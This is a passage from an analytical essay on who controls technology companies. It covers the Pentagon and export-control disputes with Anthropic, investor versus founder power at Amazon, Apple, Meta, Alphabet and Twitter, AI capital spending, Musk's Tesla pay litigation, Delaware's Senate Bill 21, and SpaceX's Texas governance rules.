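The government also makes a democratic argument in this dispute. Hegseth said that the president and the American people should decide what the military does, "not unelected tech executives". The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed a brief for the government, agrees that courts should review national security claims. But it objects to a supplier becoming embedded in military systems while keeping a private veto over lawful operations. Anyone who dislikes self-selected guardians should take this objection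 seriously. It is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company, but it doesn't justify telling defense contractors to stop all business with Anthropic.

### A license without a licensing law

The second episode began on June 12, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. Export controls let officials restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Because people anywhere can use a model offered online, these controls can in practice determine whether a company releases it at all.

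An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly did not require licensing. OpenAI then limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, nevertheless described the result as a licensing system in an October 2026 article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

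The export controls may have been a sensible response to a dangerous capability. But The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework. A company can't reliably meet standards it hasn't seen, and outsiders can't tell whether officials are applying them fairly.

### Can courts and statutes restrain officials?

Supporters of public control can reply that both episodes show what happens when officials have too much discretion. They want a legislature to define the danger and an agency to give the company notice, hear its answer and publish reasons that a court can review.

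The Pentagon dispute supports only part of this reply, because Hegseth was already acting under statutes. The law in the California case required him to find in writing that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. Lin could enforce such requirements because Congress had written them into law. But the law in the Washington case defined risk broadly and let officials act immediately in an emergency. Two judges were also reluctant to question the Pentagon's judgment about national security. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

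The export-control episode is a harder case for relying on courts to restrain the government. Congress exempted most decisions under the main export-control statute from the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies, so a company may have to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. The withdrawal also lasted only nineteen days, much less time than most lawsuits take. Judicial review would restrain a licensing agency only if the law allowed an ordinary challenge and a company could get a quick hearing. For example, an emergency order could expire after two weeks unless the agency justified it to a judge.

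Even so, Anthropic had remedies against the government that outsiders lack against a controlling founder. It obtained the Pentagon's internal memorandum, made officials defend their reasons and won an injunction within weeks of suing. A person harmed by a founder's lawful decision usually can't demand his reasons or ask a judge to overturn it. But an abusive government can do more damage than an abusive company, and it may ignore the courts. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar would therefore spread access to powerful AI among several institutions, so that no company or head of state has it alone.

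Congress could also have made the original dispute less important by passing laws on when the military may let AI kill without a human decision and how far agencies may use AI to watch Americans. Anthropic and the Pentagon would then have had to obey the same rules. Instead, they argued over two restrictions that elected legislators had never approved, and the Pentagon's alternative was to rely on laws that Amodei thought were out of date.

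## Whether investors or founders set the strategies of the large technology companies

Until legislators write such rules, whoever controls a company makes most of these choices for everybody else. People usually explain the choices of the large technology companies in one of two ways. Some think managers chase profit because investors punish anyone who doesn't. Others think founders have done largely as they pleased, and investors who disliked it could only sell their shares. Both explanations predict the same behavior when a founder and the investors want the same thing, so cases in which the founder and investors disagreed are more useful for comparing the explanations.

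### Amazon's years without profit

Jeff Bezos warned shareholders in his letter for 1997, the year Amazon listed, that he would put growth ahead of short-term profit. All Amazon shares carried one vote each, though he owned about two-fifths of them at the time. The company did not make an annual profit until 2003. In 2014, when he owned less than a fifth, it lost $241 million on sales of $89 billion while spending heavily on warehouses, data centers and new devices. Shareholders could have removed him by then, but nobody seriously tried. The share price had risen about sevenfold in ten years.

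Investors had constrained Bezos once, when he needed their money. By 2000 Amazon had borrowed roughly $2 billion, its share price was collapsing, and a Lehman Brothers analyst warned that it might run out of cash. In January 2001 Bezos cut 1,300 jobs, about 15 percent of the staff, and promised an operating profit by the end of the year.

Neither explanation fully fits Amazon. Bezos wrote that he would measure success by "the shareholder value we create over the long term", so he accepted shareholder value as the goal but rejected quick profit. Larry Page thought founders needed extra votes to be this patient, but Bezos was patient without them. However, investors may only wait this long for an unusually persuasive founder.

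### Icahn's campaign at Apple

Apple had no controlling founder in 2013. Steve Jobs had died two years earlier, every share had one vote, and the chief executive, Tim Cook, owned a tiny part of the company. Apple had $147 billion in cash. The investor Carl Icahn bought about half a percent of the shares and asked Cook to spend $150 billion on a share buyback, in which a company buys its own shares and cancels them.

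*Carl Icahn ups his stake in Apple to $2.5 billion* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2013) includes Icahn's letter urging Apple to borrow $150 billion at 3 percent and offer to buy back shares at $525 each. Icahn said this would raise earnings per share by 33 percent, and his arithmetic is right. Apple would have retired about 286 million of its 899 million shares, or 32 percent. Interest would have cost $4.5 billion a year, or roughly $3.3 billion after tax, which is 9 percent of that year's $37 billion profit. Dividing the remaining 91 percent of the profit among 68 percent of the shares gives each share about a third more.

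Icahn then assumed that the share price would rise by a third as well. That doesn't follow, because shares in a company with $150 billion of extra debt are riskier, and buyers usually pay less for each dollar of riskier earnings. A buyback at a fair price leaves the remaining shareholders no richer, since the company has fewer shares but also less cash or more debt. They gain only if the shares were cheap, as Icahn believed.

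Apple already had a $60 billion buyback program and did not adopt the one Icahn proposed. He gave up in February 2014. MacRumors' *Carl Icahn Asks for Accelerated Stock Repurchase Program* (2014) linked his decision to $14 billion of shares that Apple had just bought, while Primack (2014), in *Carl Icahn has a new message for Apple’s Tim Cook*, noted that he had failed to win over shareholder advisers. That October Icahn asked for more buybacks, arguing that the shares were worth twice their price. He sold all his shares in 2016, with a profit of about $2 billion.

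Most of the buybacks came after he left. Apple spent $166 billion on them up to fiscal 2017 and another $73 billion in fiscal 2018 alone. By the end of 2025 the total had reached $840 billion, compared with $181 billion of dividends, according to the brokerage Interactive Brokers. *Apple Q4 financials* (Evans, 2026) gives $86.4 billion for fiscal 2026, which brings the total to roughly $900 billion by that September.

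Apple gave investors its spare cash, as they broadly wanted. But there is little sign that Cook had other plans for the money, so Apple is a weak test of whether investors could have got it against his wishes. Icahn may have hastened a policy that the board had already chosen.

### Lazonick's critique of buybacks

The economist William Lazonick thinks buybacks have damaged American companies. In *Profits Without Prosperity* (2014), he studied 449 large companies from 2003 to 2012 and found that they spent 54 percent of their profits on buybacks and another 37 percent on dividends. In his view, that left little for new products or better wages. He blames a 1982 SEC rule that protects companies from manipulation charges if they keep their purchases within certain limits. He also blames share-based pay, because executives can use company money to raise the price of shares they are about to sell.

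Lazonick is particularly critical of Apple. It raised only about $100 million when it listed in 1980, and since then its shareholders have mostly bought their shares from one another. He doesn't see why they should collect hundreds of billions of dollars that employees and publicly funded research helped to create. However, people fund new companies partly because they can later sell their shares to buyers who expect a payout, and they would pay less for those shares if later buyers could expect nothing.

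Jesse Fried, who favored letting investors override Anthropic's trust, and Charles Wang answered the main argument in *Short-Termism and Capital Flows* (2019). Companies buy back shares, but they also issue new ones, often to employees. After subtracting the shares issued, Fried and Wang found that payouts by all American public companies from 2007 to 2016 came to about 41 percent of profit. Companies also deduct research spending before they report a profit, so a company could pay out all its profit and still have a large research budget. Shareholders can then invest the payouts in younger companies that need the money more.

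The best evidence for Lazonick's argument concerns companies under pressure to meet a forecast. In *The Real Effects of Share Repurchases* (2016), Heitor Almeida, Vyacheslav Fos and Mathias Kronlund compared companies that, without buybacks, would have just missed analysts' forecasts of earnings per share with companies that would have just met them. Those about to miss were much more likely to buy back shares, and they afterwards cut jobs and investment. The buybacks appear to have done real damage at those companies, but this is little evidence of what they do at a company like Apple, which had $147 billion to spare. Apple's annual research spending rose from $4.5 billion in fiscal 2013 to about $35 billion in fiscal 2025.

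Apple's early buybacks also turned out well for the shareholders who stayed. In 2016 Fortune called them misguided, because Apple had paid an average of $115 for shares then worth $95. Adjusted for a later share split, that average price is about $29, and Apple earned $8.98 per share in fiscal 2026 alone.

### What Altimeter and TCI asked for

Meta and Alphabet are better tests, because their founders could refuse investors' demands. On October 24, 2022, Brad Gerstner of the investment firm Altimeter published an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg. Botros (2022) reported that Meta's shares had lost more than 60 percent of their value that year. Zuckerberg was spending heavily on the "metaverse", a set of virtual worlds that people would enter through headsets. Gerstner complained that nobody knew what "metaverse" meant, according to Payment Expert's *Time to get fit* (2022), and wanted Meta to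 concentrate on its main business and AI.

Three weeks later Christopher Hohn of the hedge fund TCI wrote to Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive. Bloomberg quotes his complaint that Alphabet had "too many employees" and that "the cost per employee is too high". Neither investor could threaten much, because Altimeter owned only 0.1 percent of Meta (Tech Newsday, *Altimeter wants Meta to cut spending and jobs*, 2022) and TCI only 0.27 percent of Alphabet (Tech Newsday, *TCI Fund urges Google to cut costs and freeze hiring*, 2022).

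| Demand | What happened |
|---|---|
| Altimeter: cut Meta's staff costs by at least 20% | Staff fell 23% between September 2022 and the end of 2023 |
| Altimeter: cut capital spending from $30 billion a year to $25 billion | $28 billion in 2023, then $39 billion in 2024 |
| Altimeter: cap metaverse spending at $5 billion a year | The division responsible lost $16 billion in 2023 and $19 billion in 2025 |
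| TCI: cut Alphabet's staff by about 20%, to 150,000 | About 182,000 at the end of 2023 and 190,000 two years later |
| TCI: reduce losses on long-shot projects such as Waymo's self-driving cars | Losses fell from $6 billion in 2022 to $4 billion in 2023, but Alphabet kept funding Waymo |
| TCI: increase buybacks | $59 billion in 2022 and $62 billion in 2023 |

Zuckerberg first responded by forecasting even higher spending, and Meta's shares fell by about a quarter in a day. Two weeks later he cut 11,000 jobs, saying that he had wrongly expected the pandemic boom in online business to last. He cut 10,000 more the next spring. Alphabet announced 12,000 job cuts, about 6 percent of its staff, on January 20, 2023. Hohn wrote again the same day to ask for many more (Taylor, 2023, *Rishi Sunak’s old hedge fund boss*), but he didn't get them.

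The letters may not have caused the layoffs. Microsoft announced 10,000 job cuts and Amazon 18,000 that same January, and neither has a controlling founder. All four companies had hired fast during the pandemic and then faced slower sales and higher interest rates, so their managers might have cut jobs even if they cared nothing for investors' opinions.

The founders' pet projects are better evidence, because investors clearly objected and the founders went ahead anyway. Meta's metaverse division, which also makes smart glasses that have sold fairly well, lost about $77 billion between 2021 and 2025. Zuckerberg owned around 13 percent of the company, so he bore about $10 billion of the loss and other shareholders bore the rest. He finally cut about a tenth of the division's staff in January 2026, when he wanted money for AI. An ordinary chief executive would very probably have lost his job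 over such losses.

Alphabet's persistence with Waymo looks much better. Investors valued Waymo at $126 billion in February 2026, and it now carries paying passengers in several American cities. Founders overruled investors in both cases, which probably cost shareholders a great deal in the first and probably benefited them in the second.

### How pay in shares replaces votes

Nobody could vote Zuckerberg out, but his engineers could leave if the share price fell. Technology companies pay much of their staff's wages in shares, which they hand over across several years, usually four. Suppose an engineer is granted 2,000 shares when the price is $100, so that she expects 500 shares worth $50,000 each year. If the price falls by 60 percent, those 500 shares are worth $20,000, and her pay has dropped by $30,000 a year. To make up the difference, the company has to pay her cash or grant her another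 750 shares a year. The extra shares reduce the other shareholders' percentage of the company.

Meta's share-based pay came to $21 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (Gerut, 2026). A founder therefore has practical reasons to care about the share price even if he is indifferent to his own wealth. Amazon more than doubled its maximum base salary to $350,000 in early 2022, when its shares were doing poorly. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* uses the word "superstakeholders" for employees, suppliers and partners who hold such large claims on future profits that they push a company toward profit.

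Investors affect staff pay through the share price, which may explain why Zuckerberg accepted deep job cuts but kept the metaverse project. The cuts lifted the share price, which nearly tripled in 2023, and so restored the pay of everyone who remained. But staff paid in shares care about the price over the next few years, which isn't quite the same as long-run profit.

Meta bought back one-vote shares to offset the ones it was giving to staff. Zuckerberg kept his ten-vote shares, so his voting power grew. According to Gerut, buybacks helped raise it from 53.7 percent of the vote in 2013 to 60.6 percent. Lazonick treats buybacks as a way for shareholders to take money out of a company, but at Meta they also strengthened the founder's position against those shareholders.

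### Engagement at Facebook

Facebook's most criticized decisions were about how hard to compete for people's attention. Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed thousands of pages of internal documents in 2021. Several concern a 2018 change to the formula for ranking posts, which was supposed to favor "meaningful social interactions". The new formula gave one point for a like, five for a reshare or an emoji reaction, and up to thirty for a substantial comment. People comment a lot when they are angry, and Facebook's researchers found that the formula rewarded outrage.

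Facebook's software boosted posts that it predicted long chains of people would reshare. Staff proposed ending this boost, and Facebook did so for posts about politics and health. But according to notes of a 2020 meeting with Zuckerberg, he did not want to extend the change to other subjects if it would reduce interaction much.

In another experiment, which The New York Times reported in 2020, Facebook trained a model to recognize posts that users would call "bad for the world" and ranked those posts lower in the feed. People saw fewer of them but opened Facebook less often. The company instead adopted a weaker version that didn't reduce visits. According to a lawsuit by Massachusetts, Zuckerberg also lifted a ban on Instagram filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, over the objections of several executives. He argued that users wanted the filters and that nobody had shown that they were harmful.

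Investors didn't make any of these choices, though they would probably have welcomed them all. Zuckerberg could have accepted fewer visits without risking his job. The share price may have influenced him, but long before Facebook had public shareholders he was already measuring its success by how many people used it. Page hoped that founders with enough votes would look after the public even if that meant less profit. Zuckerberg had enough votes to do so, but didn't on these occasions.

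At other times Zuckerberg accepted lower engagement. In late 2017 he reduced the number of viral videos shown on Facebook, which he said cut the time people spent there by about 50 million hours a day. In July 2018 the company said that slower growth and spending on safety would reduce its profit margins, and its shares fell 19 percent in a day. Haugen chose documents that worried her, so they probably overstate how often Facebook put engagement first.

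### How Twitter's board sold to Musk

Twitter is the clearest case of investors' interests determining who runs a company. Its co-founder Jack Dorsey had only about 2 percent of its shares and no extra votes. In 2020 the hedge fund Elliott bought roughly 4 percent and tried to replace him as chief executive. He kept the job by giving Elliott a board seat, and Twitter later promised to double its revenue by the end of 2023. He stepped down in 2021, when the company was behind on its goals.

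Musk offered $54.20 a share for Twitter in April 2022, 38 percent above the price before he disclosed his stake. Delaware law didn't force the directors to sell. In 2011 a judge had let the board of Airgas, an industrial gas supplier, indefinitely block a bid the board considered too low. To do the same, Twitter's directors would have needed to believe that their own plans made the company worth more than Musk's offer, which was hard to argue after years of missed goals. They could not openly refuse just because they feared what he would do to public debate, since craigslist's owners had lost in court with a similar argument. Once directors decide to sell a company for cash, a 1986 Delaware ruling called *Revlon* requires them to seek the best price reasonably available.

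Technology shares then fell, and in July Musk tried to withdraw, accusing Twitter of understating its number of fake accounts. Twitter's shares dropped to about $33. Holding him to the contract was worth around $21 a share to its owners, or about $16 billion, so the directors sued him in Delaware four days after he tried to withdraw. By then he had mocked the company in public for months, which gave them more reason to doubt that he would run it well. Shareholders approved the sale in September. Musk gave in shortly before the trial and took over on October 27. He dismissed about half the staff within days, and has since used the service to promote his politics.

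In *How Twitter Pushed Stakeholders Under the Bus* (2023), Lucian Bebchuk, Kobi Kastiel and Anna Toniolo found that Twitter's leaders negotiated a large gain for shareholders and themselves in the sale but almost nothing for employees, despite years of statements about the company's values. The leaders could have spent even a small part of the premium on protections for staff. The directors followed their duty to shareholders, at least as most lawyers understand it, and one man came to own a major political forum as a result. A founder with majority voting control, as Zuckerberg has at Meta, could have refused the offer.

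### The AI spending boom

The disagreement has since moved to AI. Fitzgerald (2026) calculated in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditures in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Most of this money goes into data centers. The table gives his figures for planned full-year spending.

| Company | Planned in January 2026 | Planned in October 2026 | Can founders outvote everybody else? |
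|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | No |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | Yes |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | Yes |
| Microsoft | At least $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion | No |

Amazon and Microsoft, which have no controlling shareholder, are not spending noticeably less than the founder-controlled companies, which suggests that founders' freedom from investors did not cause the boom. Apple has no controlling shareholder either, but it planned to spend only about $14 billion. Apple (2026) reported record annual revenue of $479 billion, and by one analyst's figures, which Evans quotes, its free cash flow was greater than that of the four big spenders combined. The companies' lines of business seem to matter more than who controls them. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet rent computing power to other companies, and all four big spenders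 fear falling behind.

The boom has also led some companies to stop buying back shares. Gerut reports that Meta spent $26.3 billion on buybacks in 2025 but has now gone four quarters without any. Gotrade's *Apple's $100B Buyback* notes that neither Meta nor Alphabet bought back shares in the first quarter of 2026. This is a problem for Lazonick's argument, because executives with share-based pay still had strong personal reasons to continue buybacks. The companies apparently bought back shares until they thought they had a better use for the cash.

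Investors have not reacted consistently to the companies' spending plans. When Meta announced its plans in January, its shares rose about 10 percent because of a strong sales forecast. Microsoft's shares fell about 10 percent the same day because its cloud business disappointed investors, and Amazon's fell nearly 6 percent a week later. In June, Alphabet sold $85 billion of new shares, including $10 billion to the investment company Berkshire Hathaway (Dina, *Alphabet raises record $85B in equity for AI infrastructure*, 2026). Its share price dropped the next month when it raised its spending plans again (SiliconANGLE, *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again*, 2026).

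By late October, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) found strong demand for AI at Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon, and described their spending as "monstrous". *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) reported that Meta's shares fell 7 percent that month even though its revenue beat forecasts. Meta's capital spending for the quarter was $34.9 billion, more than half its revenue, and its free cash flow was minus $2.1 billion. Shares in Meta, Amazon and Alphabet rose strongly in early November. The German article *Die Schwäche der AI-Aktien wird zur Stärke der Mag 7* (2026) attributed the rise partly to hopes that doubts about AI would let these companies spend less.

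So far, falling share prices have not stopped large technology companies from spending more on AI. Meta lost $214 billion of market value in October 2025 over its AI spending, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta*, and then planned to nearly double that spending. Microsoft, whose shareholders could replace the whole board, also spent more after its share price fell one day in January. It cut its planned spending by $5 billion in October, but only because suppliers were late.

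Jensen wanted companies to ask investors for money before building anything large, and Meta may soon have to, because its cash flow is negative. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions*, thinks it will need that much, based on the company's own forecasts. Meta still had about $82 billion in cash and securities in October. That month it announced a new class of nonvoting shares. Hoffman (2026), in *Meta’s new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI*, says Meta can use them to raise cash, buy companies and recruit without weakening Zuckerberg's control.

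According to Meta's filing, the company could have raised about $700 billion by issuing ordinary shares before Zuckerberg lost his majority of the votes. He has 60.6 of every 100 votes, so Meta would have to add more than 21 new votes for every 100 that exist now. The new type of share protects him against that distant risk and also lets him sell stock without giving up votes. Founder control has clearly affected how Meta pays for AI, but there is much less evidence that it affected how much Meta spends.

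If the data centers turn out to be a mistake, Zuckerberg will bear about 13 percent of Meta's loss. The other shareholders can only sell their shares or demand a lower price for any new ones.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Famous investor letters are a poor sample, because journalists write about investors who seem to win. A better study would start from every demand, public or private, that investors made of large technology companies, and record what the managers were planning beforehand. If investors set strategy, companies should often drop plans their managers still favored, and more often where shareholders can replace the board. Researchers would have to compare companies with similar drops in share price and similar needs for outside money, because these pressures can also make managers give way, as Bezos did in 2001 without being outvoted.

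Managers' plans are usually secret, but lawsuits sometimes make board minutes and emails public. Researchers could use these to check whether an executive who abandoned a project was worried about the share price, about losing staff, or about the project itself. Such records might also settle whether Facebook's executives had investors in mind when they chose to prioritize engagement.

A slump in AI would be an even better test. If revenue disappoints and all four share prices fall, investor pressure should make Amazon and Microsoft cut their spending sooner than Meta and Alphabet, and Microsoft should return more cash to shareholders. Meta and Alphabet should keep building for as long as their founders still believe in AI and can pay for it. If all four cut back together, they were more likely following their customers and one another. Meta would be the hardest to interpret, because it rents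 out much less computing power than the other three and so has fewer customers whose demand would show it when to stop.

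## What shareholders and courts can do against a controlling founder

Meta's other shareholders had little to sue over when Zuckerberg's spending on the metaverse lost money, because the business judgment rule protects honest mistakes. Shareholders have a stronger claim when a founder does business with himself, for example when he sets his own pay or has one of his companies buy another. Delaware's courts used to examine such deals closely, but since 2024 lawmakers in Delaware and Texas have made them harder to challenge. SpaceX has used the Texas rules to leave its shareholders with very few remedies.

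### Voting, selling, inspecting and suing

A minority shareholder can't outvote a founder who holds a majority, and an index fund can't sell its shares either. Other shareholders can sell, but at a price that already reflects whatever buyers have learned about the founder. Ross Gerber, who has long invested in Musk's companies, summed up their position as "if you don't like it, you leave" in a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima (2026).

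A shareholder can also inspect the company's records and sue. If she owns shares in a Delaware company and has some credible evidence of wrongdoing, she can demand records and use them to write a complaint detailed enough to survive an early motion to dismiss. In a derivative suit, she sues on the company's behalf, and the company gets any money she recovers. In a class action, one shareholder sues for everyone who suffered the same kind of loss.

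Somebody with a few shares gains almost nothing from a derivative suit. Her lawyers usually pay the costs and hope that a court will award them a fee if they win. In one such suit, Tesla's directors agreed in 2023 to return $735 million to settle a claim that they had overpaid themselves. Shareholders of Dell Technologies won a $1 billion settlement in a class action that accused the company's founder, Michael Dell, and his partners of shortchanging them in a share exchange.

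### Musk's pay at Tesla

In 2018 Tesla's board offered Musk options to buy 1 percent of its shares for each of 12 ambitious milestones he met. Shareholders with no personal interest in the plan approved it, and Musk had met every milestone by early 2023, according to Ahmad, Bookout and colleagues (2025), in *Delaware Supreme Court Restores Musk’s 2018 Pay Package*. Richard Tornetta, who owned nine Tesla shares, sued to cancel the plan.

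Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick ruled for Tornetta in January 2024. Musk owned only about 22 percent of Tesla, but she found that he controlled the decision on his pay through his power as chief executive and his close ties to the directors who negotiated with him. He and the directors therefore had to prove that both the process and the price were fair. The shareholder vote would have shifted that burden to Tornetta if voters had been properly informed, but Tesla had described directors with close ties to Musk as independent. McCormick also doubted that Tesla needed to pay so much to keep Musk, because his shares already stood to gain about $11 billion from every $50 billion rise in the company's value.

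She canceled the options, then worth about $56 billion. Tesla's shareholders approved the package again that June, but she held that a vote after the trial could not reverse her decision.

On December 19, 2025, the Delaware Supreme Court restored Musk's options and awarded the plaintiff, Tornetta, $1. It took the narrowest of three possible paths, according to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Reinstates Musk’s Pay Package, Slashes $345 Million Fee Award* (2025). Canceling a contract should return both sides to where they started, but nobody could give Musk back six years of work. McCormick had expected the defendants to suggest a lesser remedy. According to Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Restores Musk’s Tesla Compensation*, the higher court said that this was the plaintiff's job, and Tornetta had not proved that any other remedy would work.

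Wilson Sonsini's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Rescission of Elon Musk’s Pay Package* notes that the court did not address whether Musk had controlled Tesla or whether his pay was fair. The case therefore gives little guidance on how much a founder may pay himself, but it is a reason for shareholders to ask early for a remedy that a court can still carry out years later.

The court also cut the fee for Tornetta's lawyers from $345 million to $54.5 million. That was still four times the value of their hours at normal rates, according to O'Connell (2025), in *Current Month (December 2025)*. A firm that earns four times its normal rates when it wins and nothing when it loses needs to win one case in four to break even, so lawyers have a reason to bring risky suits.

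Six weeks before that ruling, Tesla's shareholders had approved a much larger award. If Tesla reaches a market value of $8.5 trillion and meets a series of operating targets, Musk can earn about 424 million new shares, which would then be worth about $1 trillion. More than 75 percent of the votes were in favor. Musk voted his own shares, about 15 percent of the company, but the award would have passed without them.

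Tesla had about 3.3 billion shares, so the full award would leave the other shareholders better off only if it made the company about 13 percent more valuable than it would otherwise have been. Many of them evidently thought it would. But Tesla's chair had warned that Musk might leave if they refused, so some may have disliked the terms and voted for them anyway to keep him. The award gives Musk more control as well as more money, and he said he wanted enough votes to have a "strong influence" over the robots Tesla was building.

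### Senate Bill 21

*Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Recission of Musk’s 2018 Equity Award* (Sherman and Neely, 2025) notes that McCormick's ruling encouraged companies to leave Delaware. *Match Group*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in April 2024, worried controlling shareholders even more. The court held that any deal giving a controller a special benefit gets full fairness review unless both independent directors and a majority of the minority shareholders approve it. Delaware's legislature responded to both rulings with Senate Bill 21 in March 2025.

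Suppose a founder with 40 percent of the votes wants his listed company to pay $1 billion for a business he owns. Under the new law, a court would go through the following steps.

1. The court asks whether he is a controlling shareholder. He is if he has a majority of the votes or can elect a majority of the board. Otherwise he needs at least a third of the votes, plus enough managerial power to have the same influence as a majority owner. Musk's 22 percent of Tesla would not have been enough.
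2. If he is a controller, the court asks who approved the deal. The approval of a committee of disinterested directors is now sufficient, and so is a vote of the disinterested shareholders. Akin's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds SB 21* notes that this choice does not apply when a controller takes a company private, which still requires both.
3. The court checks the committee. Its members must have known the important facts and acted in good faith and without gross negligence. If the board has found a director independent under the stock exchange's rules, the court presumes that she is, and a plaintiff needs specific and substantial facts to show otherwise.
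4. If the approval was valid, the court can neither block the deal nor award damages for a breach of fiduciary duty.

The founder in this example will probably choose the committee, because he can influence who sits on the board but not how outside shareholders vote. The law also limits most inspections to formal documents such as board minutes, so shareholders will find it harder to get emails that might show a supposedly independent director was doing the founder a favor. Each change is defensible by itself, but together they let the founder avoid a shareholder vote and make it harder to prove that the committee was biased.

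A shareholder of Clearway Energy, a power company, argued that the law took away powers that the state's 1897 constitution guarantees to the Court of Chancery, and that the legislature could not apply it to earlier deals. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments on February 27, 2026, according to Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026). The Court of Chancery can still hear these cases, but the legislature may decide when a plaintiff is entitled to a remedy. The old rules still apply to suits filed by February 17, 2025.

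### Moving to Texas and Nevada

Soon after McCormick's ruling, Musk moved the legal home of SpaceX to Texas and that of his brain-implant company, Neuralink, to Nevada. Tesla's shareholders approved a move to Texas in June 2024. Dropbox and Roblox later chose Nevada, and Coinbase chose Texas. Most large companies have stayed in Delaware, but even a few departures worried the state because it depends heavily on fees from companies.

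A controlling shareholder can usually approve such a move with his own votes, and in February 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court made it harder to sue over the decision. Shareholders of the travel company Tripadvisor had objected that moving to Nevada would protect its controller from lawsuits. The court held that the business judgment rule covers the decision unless the controller is trying to escape liability for something he has already done.

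In Nevada, directors and officers normally owe damages only if their breach of duty involved intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law. Texas adopted a similar standard for listed companies in May 2025 through Senate Bill 29. The law lets companies adopt jury waivers and narrows shareholders' right to inspect records, according to Truth on the Market's *SpaceX and the New Geography of Corporate Governance* (2026). It also lets a listed company require shareholders to own up to 3 percent of its shares before they bring a derivative suit.

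SpaceX chose the full 3 percent. It expected to have about 13.08 billion shares after its listing, so a shareholder or group needs

0.03 × 13.08 billion ≈ 392 million shares.

At the offer price of $135, the shares needed to sue SpaceX cost about $53 billion. That is about three-fifths of all the shares SpaceX sold in the listing. In Delaware, Tornetta was able to sue with nine shares. Among the directors and executives in SpaceX's ownership table, only Musk and Antonio Gracias are listed with enough shares to sue the company. Gracias's firm, Valor Equity Partners, has long backed Musk and helped to run xAI.

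A percentage threshold for suing gets harder to meet as a company's value grows. At a company worth $100 million, a 3 percent stake costs $3 million, which many funds could afford. At SpaceX, perhaps only the largest fund managers could own enough, and they rarely bring such suits. A federal judge has upheld a similar threshold at another Texas company.

### Musk on both sides of the xAI merger

SpaceX agreed to buy xAI on January 31, 2026, and completed the purchase two days later. SpaceX's board valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI's board valued xAI at $250 billion, so xAI's investors got about 20 percent of the combined company. Morgan Stanley advised both sides but gave no formal opinion that the price was fair. Some SpaceX investors thought xAI's investors had received too much, according to the Journal.

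Forbes estimated that Musk owned about 42 percent of SpaceX and 49 percent of xAI before the deal. Suppose xAI was really worth $125 billion. SpaceX's old shareholders would then have exchanged a company worth $1 trillion for 80 percent of one worth $1.125 trillion, a stake worth $900 billion. Musk would have borne $42 billion of their $100 billion loss but gained $49 billion through his stake in xAI. He would have gained $7 billion overall, while SpaceX's other shareholders would have lost $58 billion.

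If SpaceX overpaid for xAI, Musk's gain would be the overpayment multiplied by the difference between his stakes in the two companies. His stakes were similar, so he had only a weak financial motive to overpay, but he also had no reason to bargain hard on SpaceX's behalf. He may also have wanted to rescue xAI, which was reportedly spending $1 billion a month more than it earned. An xAI investor told Semafor that the merger was a win for both companies but a bigger one for xAI's shareholders, and that Musk "couldn't leave xAI alone".

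The columnist Matt Levine, quoted in The D&O Diary's *The SpaceX xAI Merger* (2026), wrote that a merger between two listed companies under Musk's control would normally involve an independent committee, outside advisers and a shareholder vote, and that somebody would then dislike the deal and sue. Shareholders did sue after Tesla paid $2.6 billion in 2016 for SolarCity, a solar company founded by Musk's cousins and chaired by Musk. Musk had to defend the price at trial, and he won. The judge criticized Tesla's process but found that the deal had not harmed Tesla financially, according to JD Supra's *Jane, Stop This Crazy Thing*.

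People who first bought SpaceX shares in June generally can't bring a derivative suit over the February merger, because Texas requires the plaintiff to have owned shares at the time of the deal.

### The terms of SpaceX's listing

SpaceX's shares began trading on June 12. The company raised $75 billion, which grew to about $85.7 billion when the banks used their option to buy more shares, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). Musk kept about 82 percent of the votes. Only the holders of most of the ten-vote Class B shares can remove him as chief executive or chairman, and he owns more than nine-tenths of those, so other shareholders cannot remove him without his consent.

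About a quarter of Elon Musk's votes at SpaceX come from shares he hasn't earned. In early 2026 the company granted him 1.3 billion Class B shares on several conditions. Most of them require a permanent Mars colony of at least a million people, and the rest require enormous data centers in space. He can vote all the shares in the meantime. Class B shares elect a majority of the board. If he sold every share he owns outright, the unearned ones would still make up nearly three-quarters of Class B, so he could still control the board.

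SpaceX's charter also lets Musk compete with the company and take certain business opportunities elsewhere. In the New York property case, Salmon lost because he took a business opportunity without telling his partner.

The table compares SpaceX's rules with Delaware's before and after Senate Bill 21.

| What a shareholder might do | Delaware in 2024 | Delaware now | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a proposal to a vote | Federal rules accept $2,000 of shares held for three years | The same | Needs 3% of the voting shares, and must solicit holders of 67% of the votes |
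| Get internal emails | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely |
| Challenge a deal with the controller | Full fairness review unless a committee and the minority both approved | No remedy if either approved, except when he takes the company private | Must prove fraud, intentional misconduct or a similarly serious breach |
| Bring a derivative suit | One share is enough | One share is enough | Needs 3% of the shares |
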